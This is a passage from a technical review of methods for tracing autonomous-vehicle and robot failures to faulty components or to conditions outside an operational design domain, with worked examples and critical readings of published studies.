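A more reliable way to find the faulty component is to replace its output with the correct one, rerun the event and see whether the failure disappears. Deleting the output would not work, because the next component needs an input. A simulator can supply correct outputs for perception, prediction and localisation, since it knows where every object is and where it will go. It can also stand in for control by moving the car exactly along the planned path. Nobody has a perfect planner, however, so Wan and colleagues identify planning failures by elimination:

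1. Replace the outputs of prediction, localisation and control together. If the failure still happens, planning is responsible.
2. Otherwise, replace the outputs of perception, prediction, control and localisation one at a time, in that order. Stop at the first replacement that prevents the failure.
3. Find the latest moment from which correct outputs would still have prevented it. (If planning is responsible, find the first plan that broke a driving rule instead.)

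The last step uses a binary search, which halves the remaining stretch of the run with each rerun. A component produces at least 600 outputs in a one-minute test, and ten reruns are enough to search 600.

The correct forecast comes directly from the simulator, so replacing prediction's output with it also corrects perception's errors about the trailer. With the errors of 4 m and 1 m, replacing either module's output prevents the collision. The procedure selects perception only because step 2 tries it first.

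Two components can also contribute separately to a failure. At 36 km/h, the shuttle had to start braking about 17 m before the trailer, but it started only 3.5 m away. The table gives two ways that perception could have reported the trailer late and control could have been slow to apply the brakes, depending on how far away the trailer was when it first became visible.

| Trailer visible from | Distance lost by perception | Distance lost by control | Braking starts if perception is correct | Braking starts if control is correct |
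|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 20 m | 16.5 m | 23.5 m before (stops) | 20 m before (stops) |
| 25 m | 11 m | 10.5 m | 14.5 m before (hits) | 14 m before (hits) |

If the trailer was visible from 40 m, correcting either component would prevent the collision, so the procedure would identify perception and stop before testing control. If the trailer was visible from only 25 m, neither correction alone would prevent it, and the procedure would end without identifying a component. Engineers can avoid both problems by testing every component and then every pair. Treating the two errors like obstacles in a scene gives each a degree of responsibility of 1 in the 40 m case and 1/2 in the 25 m case.

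Wan and colleagues report that their tool, tested on a benchmark of real bugs and deliberately injected faults, identified the right component every time and the right individual output in more than 98% of cases. Such a benchmark needs a known cause for each failure, so it probably contains few cases like these two.

Even if replacing a component's output prevents the crash, that doesn't prove the component was defective. The simulator's object list includes the trailer even if glare hid it from every sensor, so using that list can prevent a crash that no real perception system could have. The method also attributes a crash to planning whenever replacing the other components doesn't help, so it counts a crash that no planner could have avoided as a planning failure.

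### Crashes that other vehicles caused

Unavoidable crashes are common in simulated testing. *DiaVio* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 240 hours of automated testing produced 1,109 crashes, all solely the fault of other vehicles. The paper's tool identifies such cases before anyone looks for a faulty component. Without replaying the crash, it converts the simulator's records into a structured description of the road, the weather, each vehicle's actions and any traffic rules broken. A language model trained on real accident reports then identifies the vehicle responsible and classifies the crash as one of six types.

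DiaVio correctly identified the vehicle at fault in 93.84% of 211 simulated crashes and the type of crash in 96.21%. It took two hours, while two researchers needed three days to do the same work by hand. Always blaming the other vehicle would already have been right about fault 76% of the time, because the tested car caused only 50 of the crashes. The counts imply that in all 13 of its mistakes about responsibility, DiaVio blamed the tested car for a crash that another vehicle had caused, so these mistakes waste engineers' time but don't hide any of the tested car's faults.

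### Replaying an accident

ROCAS looks for the faulty component without needing a correct version of its output. Feng and colleagues compare the accident with a very similar run that ends safely:

1. Replay the accident in a simulator, using the logged positions of the car and everything around it.
2. Change the surroundings as little as possible until the accident no longer happens. Whatever had to change is the "triggering entity", and the safe run becomes the reference.
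3. Compare the messages that components sent each other in the two runs, and find the component whose messages diverged first.
4. Restore the original surroundings. Change that component's settings as little as possible until the accident no longer happens, without altering how the car drove beforehand.

The tool scores the difference between the two runs' messages at each moment, from 0 (identical) to 1. The runs should be nearly the same for the first few seconds, so the early scores show how much noise to expect. An algorithm then looks for sudden jumps above that level, working back from control through the components that feed it. It links two jumps only if they are at most three seconds apart. The earliest divergence isn't necessarily the cause, so step 4 tests for causation.

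In the roundabout accident, removing the truck prevented the stop. The messages pointed to perception. With the truck present, raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 also prevented the stop, but raising the car's maximum speed did not.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, involving LAV and Baidu's Apollo driving software. ROCAS found the triggering entity for all 12 types and a responsible setting for ten. The other two had no responsible setting because the software lacked a feature, such as a way for a stationary car to avoid a vehicle that hit it from the side. Narrowing the search to one component ruled out an average of 85.8% of Apollo's 1,114 settings, and a search without this step found nothing in 12 hours.

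However, a setting that prevents an accident may not be what was wrong. In another accident, LAV stopped for a traffic light meant for a different direction. ROCAS raised the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which hides the mistake and might also make the car ignore red lights that do apply to it. Feng and colleagues tested their new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and the cars completed more of their missions than before. But runs so similar to the originals are a weak test of how the cars respond to other red lights. They acknowledge that a person still has to work out why a setting matters, and that their method can help tune settings but not fix them.

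### Causal graphs learned from data

The substitution test and ROCAS both rely on a known diagram of which component feeds which. Without one, engineers can use an algorithm to learn a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the second. The algorithm tests which variables are statistically independent of each other, and which become independent once others are held fixed.

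*Why did I fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) used this approach to explain why robots fail to stack one cube on another. It simulated 20,000 attempts with random values for two sideways offsets, the drop height and the cube colours. The learned graph had arrows to success from the offsets and the drop height, but not from the colours. Because these values were set at random, no hidden factor could have produced the links.

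They then divided each offset into five intervals and the drop height into seven, and estimated the chance of success for every combination. To explain a failure, their program starts from the combination in which it happened and changes one variable by one interval at a time until it reaches the nearest combination with a predicted success rate above 80%.

In one example, the robot dropped a cube from 5 cm, with an offset of 1.5 cm in one direction. The predicted chance of success was 58%. Lowering the drop by one interval raised it to 91%, so the program's explanation was that the robot had dropped the cube from too high. Reducing the offset by one interval would also have been enough. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro note that the order of the search determines which explanation comes first.

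Either explanation could be wrong about the particular failure. At the original height, 42 of every 100 attempts fail, compared with 9 at the lower height. If lowering the drop never causes a failure, it would prevent 33 of those 42 failures, or 79%, by the same reasoning as for the delivery robots.

The model's predicted success rates agreed moderately well with those of two real robots, by about 70% on average and by 72% in a second task, dropping a ball into a container. The paper illustrates the model's explanations with examples but doesn't score them against known causes. In the container task, the algorithm that learned the graph from data found links among a container's type, height, size and curvature but could not tell which way four of the arrows should point, so the researchers set their directions by hand.

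A failure may begin several actions before it becomes visible. In a tower of cubes, a slightly off-centre second cube can stay in place until the robot adds the third or fourth. *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) therefore included earlier actions in the graph and let the robot correct its position whenever the model predicted a failure. This prevented about 75% of errors when the robot stacked three cubes in a row and 97% when it stacked only one.

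If a graph has an exact equation for each variable, engineers can also trace a single failure to its root causes. For the misplaced trailer, the equation would be

forecast error = perception error + prediction's own error.

The log records a 5 m error in the forecast and a 4 m error in perception, so prediction's own error was 1 m. The engineers then set one component's own error to its normal value, here zero, and recalculate everything that depends on it. In this counterfactual, resetting perception's error leaves the forecast 1 m out, while resetting prediction's leaves it 4 m out, so only perception's error was necessary for the collision. The substitution test could not separate the two errors because a correct forecast removes both. The result depends on the accuracy of the equation, and the errors of real components seldom simply add up.

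### Diagnosis from a recording alone

Many real incidents have no simulation to rerun. An incident with one of Volvo's driverless mining trucks leaves a recording of several gigabytes and often only a short ticket, which may give the wrong time and a mistaken theory of the cause. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl et al., 2026) presents a system of language-model agents that uses these records and the truck's source code to propose causes.

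The method first finds the last moment of normal operation and the first error. Conventional software picks out unusual signals around that time, and a language model condenses them into a timeline. Up to five agents then investigate separately. One builds a fault tree, which works back from the symptom through the combinations of events that could produce it. Another looks for less obvious explanations, a third traces the code, and a fourth checks recent code changes. Only the fifth receives the theory of the person who reported the failure, so that theory can't bias the others. Another model rates the merged hypotheses, and those that several agents reached independently rank higher.

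The researchers tested the system on 12 past incidents with known fixes, giving it only the code from before each fix. They compared it with a single agent that had the same model and tools.

| Faulty location identified | Agent team, top hypothesis | Single agent, top hypothesis | Agent team, top three | Single agent, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
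| File | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Function | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The team may be better than the single agent, but 12 incidents are too few to show it. The two systems' top three hypotheses differed in whether they included the correct file in only four incidents. The team alone found the file in three of these, and the single agent alone found it in one. Two equally good systems would split four such incidents at least that unevenly 62.5% of the time. The team also cost more, with a median of $8.69 per incident compared with $0.94 for the single agent.

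A hypothesis can name the right file without explaining the failure. One Volvo engineer accepted at least one of the team's top three hypotheses in nine incidents, but another did so in only four. In three incidents, the team named a file or module that the fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation. In another, both engineers accepted the top hypothesis even though it named none of the 17 files that the fix changed.

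One incident shows why the reporter's theory needs separate treatment. A truck with a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeat runs it drove over. The reporter had seen it briefly exceed the limit and blamed speed control. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed that theory. In fact, the truck searched for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, so going slightly too fast had switched the search off. One of the team's agents, which had not seen the reporter's theory, worked this out, but its hypothesis ranked only third because no other agent had proposed it.

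The system does not rerun anything, so its hypotheses remain untested until an engineer checks them. Seegers and colleagues suggest simulating each hypothesis as a next step.

### How failure rates combine

Engineers who want to prevent future accidents also need to know which component's failures add most to the risk. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much risk comes from failures of perception and how much from failures of "driving policy", meaning planning plus any safety monitor that checks it. The simulated car has eight possible states, depending on whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, above or below 15 m/s, and braking for a hazard or not. The rates at which it changes state come from recordings of human drivers. During a hazard, perception may momentarily fail to detect the hazard, or the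 policy may respond badly to a hazard that perception detected.

With a perfect policy and a perception system that overlooks one hazard in 1,000, the chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours of driving was about 0.1%. With perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, it was 1.2%. The second figure is about 12 times the first, not two orders of magnitude larger as the paper states. This ratio doesn't show that policy matters 12 times as much as perception, because the perception input is a probability per hazard and the policy input is a rate over time.

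The experiments in which both components can fail are more informative. A simplified formula captures the main result:

accident rate during a hazard ≈ (1 − p) · a + p · b,

where p is the chance that perception overlooks the hazard at first, a is the policy's failure rate when perception detects it on time, and b is the rate when perception detects it late. In one experiment, p was 10⁻⁴, a was 10⁻⁵ and b was 10⁻³. The first term is then about 10⁻⁵ and the second is 10⁻⁷. Late detection makes the policy 100 times more likely to fail, but it is so rare that it accounts for only about 1% of the risk. This is why Popov and colleagues found that changing b hardly affected the results, while changing a affected them strongly.

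That conclusion depends on nearly perfect perception. If perception missed one hazard in 100, the two terms would be about equal, and if it missed more, it would account for most of the risk. Popov and colleagues describe miss rates of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 as probably very optimistic.

### When there are no components to replace

An end-to-end network has no object list or forecast to correct. Feng and colleagues state that for such a system, ROCAS could identify only the triggering entity, not the faulty component or setting. *Drivora* (2026), which presents a simulation platform for testing driving systems, describes a car that stood still for a long time because its vision-language driving system had misread a speed-limit sign as a stop sign. In a pipeline, engineers could change the label from "stop sign" to "speed limit" and see whether the car moved off. A fully end-to-end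 network has no such label to change, though engineers can still remove or alter the sign in the image.

Some end-to-end designs still produce a list of objects as an intermediate step. Replacing that list with a correct one is a weaker test than in a pipeline, because planning may also receive information from perception through hidden features. If the replacement has no effect, perception could still be at fault.

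Engineers can also measure or change the network's internal activity. Gagvani and colleagues measured how much of it came from the camera image. Activation patching is the closest equivalent of the substitution test. For the misread sign, engineers would run the network on the scene with and without the sign, then copy one layer's activity from the run without the sign into the run with it. If the car then moves off, the signal that kept it stationary passes through that layer. If the model also outputs reasons for its actions, they might mention a stop sign, but those reasons need testing too.

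Patching locates a signal, but it can't show that a layer made a mistake. The copied activity comes from a scene with no sign, not from a network that read the sign correctly, and nobody knows what a hidden layer's correct activity would be.

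## Which condition took the system outside its operational design domain?

A shuttle with no faulty component can still crash if it drives in conditions it was not designed for. Investigators therefore compare the conditions at the time of the crash with the limits of the shuttle's operational design domain (ODD). This comparison is easy to calculate, but the result depends on how engineers wrote the limits.

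### Tables, boxes and notches

An ODD has two parts, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. The taxonomy lists the conditions and the range allowed for each, such as rain of up to 4 mm/h. The ontology describes how the conditions depend on each other. For example, the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed.

The simplest format is a table like the shuttle's. ASAM's OpenODD format puts similar information in a structured text file that software can read. A table of separate limits describes a box with one dimension per condition, so it can't make the limit on one condition depend on another. Suppose the operator also wants the shuttle to stay below 30 km/h whenever the rain exceeds 2 mm/h. A trip at 32 km/h in 3 mm/h of rain meets every limit in the table but breaks this rule.

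The rule cuts a notch out of the box. Some researchers describe ODDs as convex polytopes, which are regions with flat sides and no dents, but a region with a notch is not convex. Another option is to split the ODD into several "micro-ODDs". For the shuttle, one box could cover light rain at up to 40 km/h and another heavier rain at up to 30 km/h.

### The margin to each limit

To measure how close a system came to leaving its ODD, engineers can calculate a margin for each condition. If L is the limit and x is the actual value, then

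margin = (L − x) / L for an upper limit, and
margin = (x − L) / L for a lower limit.

A negative margin means that the condition has passed its limit.

| Condition | ODD limit | At the collision | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | at most 4 mm/h | 6 mm/h | −50% |
| Visibility | at least 150 m | 180 m | +20% |
| Speed | at most 40 km/h | 32 km/h | +20% |

Only rain has a negative margin, so rain alone caused the exit. Engineers can establish this without a simulator because the limits define what counts as an exit.

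Other exits have more than one cause. If visibility had been 120 m, correcting only the rain or only the visibility would have left the shuttle outside its ODD. By the definition used for obstacles, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the exit. On the trip that breaks only the combined rule, either lighter rain or a lower speed would have kept the shuttle inside its ODD, so both have a degree of responsibility of 1.

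The same percentage margin can provide different amounts of safety. The shuttle's 20% margins are 30 m for visibility and 8 km/h for speed, and because braking distance grows with the square of speed, driving 20% below the speed limit shortens it by 36%. The formula also fails for a temperature limit of 0 °C, since it would divide by zero, and it doesn't apply to conditions such as road type, which are either allowed or not. If the visibility sensor can be wrong by 40 m, the true visibility may have been 140 m, which would put the shuttle outside its domain on visibility too, despite the calculated +20%.

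### Did the exit cause the crash?

Rain took the shuttle outside its operational design domain, but that doesn't prove it caused the collision. In the earlier reruns without the van's headlights and the floodlight, the shuttle stopped in time in the same heavy rain. The rain therefore wasn't enough to cause the collision by itself, though it may have been necessary.

To find out, the engineers would rerun the event and change only the rain. A rerun at 4 mm/h, just inside the shuttle's ODD, would test whether the *excess* rain mattered. A rerun at 0 mm/h would test whether rain mattered at all.

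| Rerun at 4 mm/h | Rerun at 0 mm/h | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | The collision needed more rain than the ODD allows |
| Hits trailer | Stops | The collision needed rain, but an allowed amount was enough |
| Hits trailer | Hits trailer | The collision did not need rain |

The middle result would worry the operator most, because it means the same crash could happen inside the ODD. In both reruns, the engineers should let the simulator recalculate visibility for the new amount of rain, because keeping it at 180 m would hide any effect that rain has through visibility. As with the obstacle tests, they may need to repeat the runs because of sensor noise.

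### Inside or outside, failed or not

Since exits and failures can each happen without the other, a trip can end in four ways.

| Case | What it suggests about the system | What it suggests about the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Inside, no failure | It worked as intended | The limits may be adequate |
| Inside, failure | It may have a defect | The limits may be too loose or omit a condition that matters |
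| Outside, no failure | It coped, but should not have kept driving | The limits may be stricter than necessary |
| Outside, failure | It did not respond to the exit in time | The broken limit may be justified, but only a rerun can show whether it mattered |

None of these is conclusive after one trip. Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that a neural network will always get some inputs wrong, so a single failed test doesn't show that it is defective. If the customer accepts one error in 10,000, an isolated failure inside the ODD may be one of those accepted errors.

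After a failure outside the ODD, the timing of the exit matters because it determines how long the system had to respond. If the rain had been getting heavier by 0.2 mm/h every minute, it passed the limit ten minutes before the collision, and the shuttle had plenty of time to pull over. A cloudburst five seconds before the collision would have left the shuttle almost no time. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* explains why exits need their own safeguards. Developers use the ODD to narrow what a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) has to cover, so the safety case is complete only if it also shows that the vehicle will not leave the ODD.

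Data from many trips can show whether the ODD's limits separate safer conditions from more dangerous ones. Suppose 20 of 9,500 trips inside the ODD end in failure, and 10 of 500 trips outside it. The failure rate is 0.21% inside and 2% outside, so the limits do separate them. But two-thirds of the failures happened inside the ODD, so leaving it can't explain them.

### Boundaries derived from data

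Engineers usually set an ODD's limits from expert knowledge early in development. *Defining Operational Conditions*, from January 2026, instead derives the boundary from records of conditions in which a system has operated. It treats each recorded set of conditions as an anchor point xᵢ and surrounds it with a bell-shaped score, αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards zero with distance. The scores combine into one "affinity":

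α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x)).

A set of conditions x is inside the ODD if α(x) is at or above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the shuttle has driven in 3 mm/h and 4 mm/h of rain, and each bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 mm/h. At 5 mm/h, the two scores are 0.14 and 0.61, so the affinity is 1 − 0.86 × 0.39 = 0.66. At 6 mm/h, the affinity is 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, 5 mm/h is inside the ODD and 6 mm/h is outside. Repeated trips in identical rain count as one anchor, so driving the same route in the same weather every day doesn't extend the boundary.

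The method sets the width of the curves from the typical distance between neighbouring anchors, and gives isolated anchors narrower curves. It uses held-back records to set the threshold, for example so that it wrongly excludes no more than about 10% of similar future conditions. If engineers also supply conditions they know are outside the ODD, the method shrinks the most influential curves nearby until the affinity at those points is low enough.

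The paper tested this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. Engineers already knew the correct operational design domain for both, so the paper could check the derived boundaries against it.

| Measure | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of accepted test conditions that were truly inside | over 99% | over 99% |
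| Share of truly inside conditions that the method accepted | 59% | 46% |

Few of the conditions the method accepted were thus outside the true ODD, but it rejected around half of the true ODD. This is compatible with the 10% target because that target applies to conditions like the recorded ones, and many of the test conditions were in parts of the ODD that the recorded aircraft never visited.

In another test, the researchers removed all anchors from one region of the vertical system's ODD and treated that region as forbidden. A convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the anchors, wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points there. The affinity method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when it used the forbidden points as examples.

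Affinity falls gradually, so it could trigger a warning before an exit. But it combines all the conditions into one number, so it doesn't show failure investigators which one caused the exit. Engineers could work this out by resetting one condition at a time and recalculating the affinity. In the two-anchor example, reducing the rain from 6 to 4 mm/h raises the affinity from 0.14 to 1.

The bigger limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the boundary shows where data are dense, not where the system is safe. If the shuttle often drives at dusk, its derived ODD will include dusk, even though in the simulated trips failures in dry weather were five times as common at dusk as by day.

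### How likely each condition is

A list of limits also doesn't say how often the allowed conditions occur. Wiesbrock's model, from September 2026, adds this information in a "probabilistically extended ontology", which engineers build as follows:

1. Divide each condition into classes, such as no rain, rain, heavy rain and snow.
2. State how often each class occurs overall, using sources such as weather records.
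3. Describe how conditions depend on each other, either with a rule ("no snow when it is warm") or with a curve, such as temperature over the course of a day.
4. Use an algorithm to find probabilities for all the combinations. They must match the frequencies from step 2 and follow the dependencies from step 3 as closely as possible, with some added noise if the engineers want a looser link.

Dependencies between conditions can change a failure rate considerably. The shuttle's failure rate was estimated at 0.71% by assuming that rain and dusk were independent and therefore occurred together on 5% of trips. If rain were more common at dusk and the two occurred together on 8% of trips, the rate would rise to 0.85%, even if the overall frequency of each stayed the same.

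Wiesbrock also gives formulas for how many randomly drawn tests are enough. Engineers would need about 31,500 tests to check whether a system fails in fewer than one case in 1,000, if its true failure rate is half that and they accept a 5% risk of each kind of wrong verdict.

An average over the whole ODD can hide a serious weakness. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a train may miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. If it misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people and one in 50 million dark-skinned people, and both groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million. The train then roughly meets the requirement but misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often as light-skinned people. To prevent this, testers can draw separate tests for each group and apply the requirement to each.

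Wiesbrock recommends that engineers keep dividing the conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. The shuttle's ODD would not meet this standard because it treats all dry trips alike, although they fail more often at dusk. It should therefore distinguish between levels of light. Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly ever reach this ideal, but argues that even a rough model is better than none.

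The paper's demonstration generates railway scenes with tracks, signals, weather and road crossings, but doesn't measure the failure rate of any AI system. It also leaves out dependencies between road users, such as cars slowing down near a crossing.

### Monitors that learn to predict an exit

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, derive the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD) from the system's behaviour. They run a black-box system many times in simulation and train a monitor to predict, from observable conditions, when the system is about to break its specification. A bachelor's thesis, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), restates the formal definition of the ODD behind this approach. Under that definition, a history of observations is inside the ODD if, after every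 run that could have produced it, the system is certain to meet its specification for the next d steps.

Unlike a table of limits, this definition ensures that a system inside its ODD can't fail within the next d steps, because any conditions that could lead to a failure that soon are outside the ODD. An actual monitor only approximates this boundary, so it sometimes misses a failure or raises a false alarm.

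Torfah and colleagues tested their method on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using images from a camera on the wing. The specification requires the aircraft to get within 2.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. The researchers simulated 500 runs with different weather, times of day and starting positions. For each moment, they recorded whether the aircraft would meet a slightly relaxed version of the specification, starting five time steps later. They then trained a decision tree (a sequence of simple questions about the conditions) on these records, penalising missed failures more heavily than false alarms.

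The first monitor raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather. The researchers had seen the aircraft leave the runway in most runs under these conditions, and noticed that its shadow confused the network. On very cloudy afternoons, when the aircraft cast no shadow, the monitor raised far fewer alarms. The monitor is a decision tree, so people can read its rules to help explain the exits it predicts.

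But in many runs the aircraft still left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The monitor didn't take skid marks as an input, so Torfah and colleagues trained a second monitor that did. After ten time steps on skid marks, the second monitor switched to a safe controller that stood in for a human pilot, and it switched back once the aircraft was past them. They illustrate the improvement with example runs but don't report error rates.

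A monitor that always raises an alarm never misses a failure, so counting missed failures is not enough to evaluate a monitor. Cluitmans therefore measured how often a simulated car still hit a parked car and how often the monitor raised an alarm. In simple scenes, decision trees kept collisions very rare without excessive alarms. In more complex scenes, they raised alarms far more often than collisions occurred. Nesterini, Bartocci and Gambi (2025) build on Torfah and colleagues' work by searching for monitors that minimise both false alarms and missed violations.

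### Noise limits for a driving model

A system may also need different limits for different tasks. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) examined this for Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model (VLA) with 10 billion parameters that also outputs reasons for its decisions. Both researchers work at NVIDIA, which supplied the driving footage. They altered each of 1,996 real driving clips in eight ways: four levels of random pixel noise, two levels of fog, one darker version and one brighter version. This produced 15,968 altered clips.

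The noise limit for a type of scene was the highest tested noise level (σ = 10, 30, 50 or 70) at which the average path error stayed less than 15% above its value for clean images. For all clips together, the limit was σ = 50.

To measure severity, they used only the 5,443 pairs in which the alteration changed the model's stated reasons. These pairs also tended to have larger path changes. For each pair, they measured the total distance between the paths planned from the clean and altered images, then fitted a mixture of bell curves to these distances. The best fit had six curves, which they treat as severity bands.

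| Band | Average path difference | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | 5.3 m | 35% |
| C1 | 16.0 m | 31% |
| C2 | 29.4 m | 17% |
| C3 | 47.2 m | 11% |
| C4 | 76.0 m | 4% |
| C5 | 124.2 m | 1% |

The distances combine the differences at 64 points along the path, so a distance of 124 m doesn't mean the car would end up 124 m away. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the top two bands "high-severity", though they have no data on whether any of these paths would have led to a collision.

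| Scene | Clips | Noise limit (σ) | 95% interval | High-severity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 10–70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30–70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30–70 | 3.3% |
| Right turn | 40 | 70 | 50–70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 50–70 | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 50–70 | 8.8% |
| Nudging right | 7 | 30 | 30–70 | 13.6% |

On these figures, stop signals tolerate more noise than lane keeping, but their failures are four times as likely to be severe. Priyadershi and Frtunikj explain that traffic lights and stop signs stand out even in a noisy image, while lane keeping depends on finer details that noise obscures sooner. Misreading a stop signal may flip the plan between stopping and driving on, which changes the whole path, whereas lane-keeping errors are usually small drifts.

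The difference in severity, about 71 of 602 pairs for stop signals versus 13 of 450 for lane keeping, is fairly convincing. The same clip can appear up to eight times, so the pairs aren't independent, but the gap would still be about twice its standard error with an eighth as many pairs.

The difference in noise tolerance is much weaker. All the intervals extend to 70, and when the researchers repeatedly resampled the clips, only 56% of the samples gave stop signals a limit of 70. For the clips with a scene label, the combined limit is 50 rather than 70 because the average error at the highest noise level was 2.214 m, half a centimetre over the budget of 2.209 m. The 15% rule also favours stop signals. Their error on clean images was 2.47 m, compared with 1.31 m for lane keeping, so the rule allows them 37 cm of extra error and lane keeping only 20 cm.

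Across all eight alterations, the model's reasons changed in 25% of stop-signal pairs and 26% of lane-keeping pairs, so the counts also don't show that failures at stop signals are rarer overall. Fog affected stop signals particularly badly, so a high tolerance for noise is weak evidence of tolerance for other conditions.

The six bands may not correspond to six kinds of failure, because a single smooth distribution with a long tail can also take several bell curves to fit. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat the bands only as a summary of this data set.

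Their main proposal, that an ODD should state both a noise limit and a high-severity rate for each type of scene, doesn't depend on the bands being distinct. Separate limits would change what counts as an exit from the ODD. At a noise level of 60, a car approaching a stop sign has a margin of −20% under the general limit of 50 but +14% under the limit of 70 for that scene. A severity rate would also indicate how bad a failure is likely to be, which a margin does not.

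### Conditions that nobody listed

Every margin depends on people choosing the right conditions, and they may overlook conditions that matter to a neural network. A human pilot can follow a runway in clear afternoon sunshine, so few people would think to exclude those conditions from TaxiNet's ODD. The shuttle's ODD has the same weakness because it sets no limit on light or glare. If glare hid the trailer, the shuttle was unsafe despite three positive margins.

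Engineers can add conditions as failures reveal them, as Torfah and colleagues did with skid marks, but only if the failure turns up in testing and someone recognises its cause. Adding conditions also makes the ODD harder to cover. With 16 times of day, six cloud types, four levels of rain, eight starting positions and a yes-or-no entry for skid marks, TaxiNet already has 6,144 combinations, and each further yes-or-no condition would double that number.

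When engineers derive the boundary from data, they don't have to guess the limits, but they still have to choose the conditions. If nobody records glare, the boundary can't depend on it. Wiesbrock's test of equal failure rates is more useful here because it can reveal that a condition is missing. If trips with the same rain, visibility and speed fail much more often on one street than on another, engineers know to look for another condition, such as a floodlight.

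Conditions that people choose may also be worth keeping, because an operator can check a rain forecast before sending a shuttle out, and a monitor can use only what it can measure while the system is running. Torfah and colleagues suggest that TaxiNet's monitor should use the weather and time of day rather than the camera images, because the images may be unreliable in the situations the monitor is meant to detect.

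Engineers can supplement the list with a score for how much an image differs from the network's training data. The score could rise in response to glare that nobody had listed, but the shuttle's engineers could not tell from a high score alone whether the glare, the rain or the trailer caused it.

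## What do uncertainty and novelty scores say about a failure?

Engineers can calculate an uncertainty score and a novelty score from the shuttle's log. The uncertainty score estimates how doubtful the model's output is, and the novelty score measures how far an input lies from the model's training data.

### Disagreement between networks

To estimate uncertainty, engineers often train a deep ensemble, which is several copies of a network trained on the same data from different random starting points, and compare the copies' outputs. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. Many settings of a network's parameters fit the training data about equally well, so a prediction should average over all of them. Computing that average is impractical for a large network, so an ensemble approximates it with a few samples. Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that needs less compute, in which engineers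 run one network many times with different randomly chosen units switched off.

Let pₖ be network k's estimate of the probability that the lane ahead is blocked, and p̄ the average estimate. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits the total uncertainty like this:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₖ(1 − pₖ) + variance of pₖ

The first term on the right is the aleatoric uncertainty, the doubt within each network's own estimate. The second is the epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement between networks. (A more common version uses entropy instead of variance but has the same structure.)

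Suppose the shuttle's engineers run four networks on three images of a trailer that blocks the lane. The numbers are hypothetical.

| Image | Estimates that the lane is blocked | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray half hides the trailer | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| A floodlight shines from behind it | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| Glare hides it | 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.000 |

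The average estimate is 0.5 for both of the first two images, but they are usually interpreted very differently. High aleatoric uncertainty points to an ambiguous scene, so more training images would not help much, though a second sensor might. High epistemic uncertainty points to missing data, so the engineers should collect more images of trailers with a light behind them. The third image has hardly any uncertainty of either kind, even though all four networks are wrong.

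### Missing data or an ambiguous scene?

Several studies cast doubt on whether engineers can separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites evidence that the two estimates were almost perfectly correlated in an ensemble trained on ImageNet-1k, a large collection of labelled photographs. Aleatoric estimates were also about as good as epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar images, a task meant for epistemic estimates.

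*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports slightly better results for ensembles. Neither of the two standard methods it tested fully separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but ensembles trained from scratch came closest. On ImageNet-1k, their epistemic estimates behaved as intended, but their aleatoric estimates still included some epistemic uncertainty.

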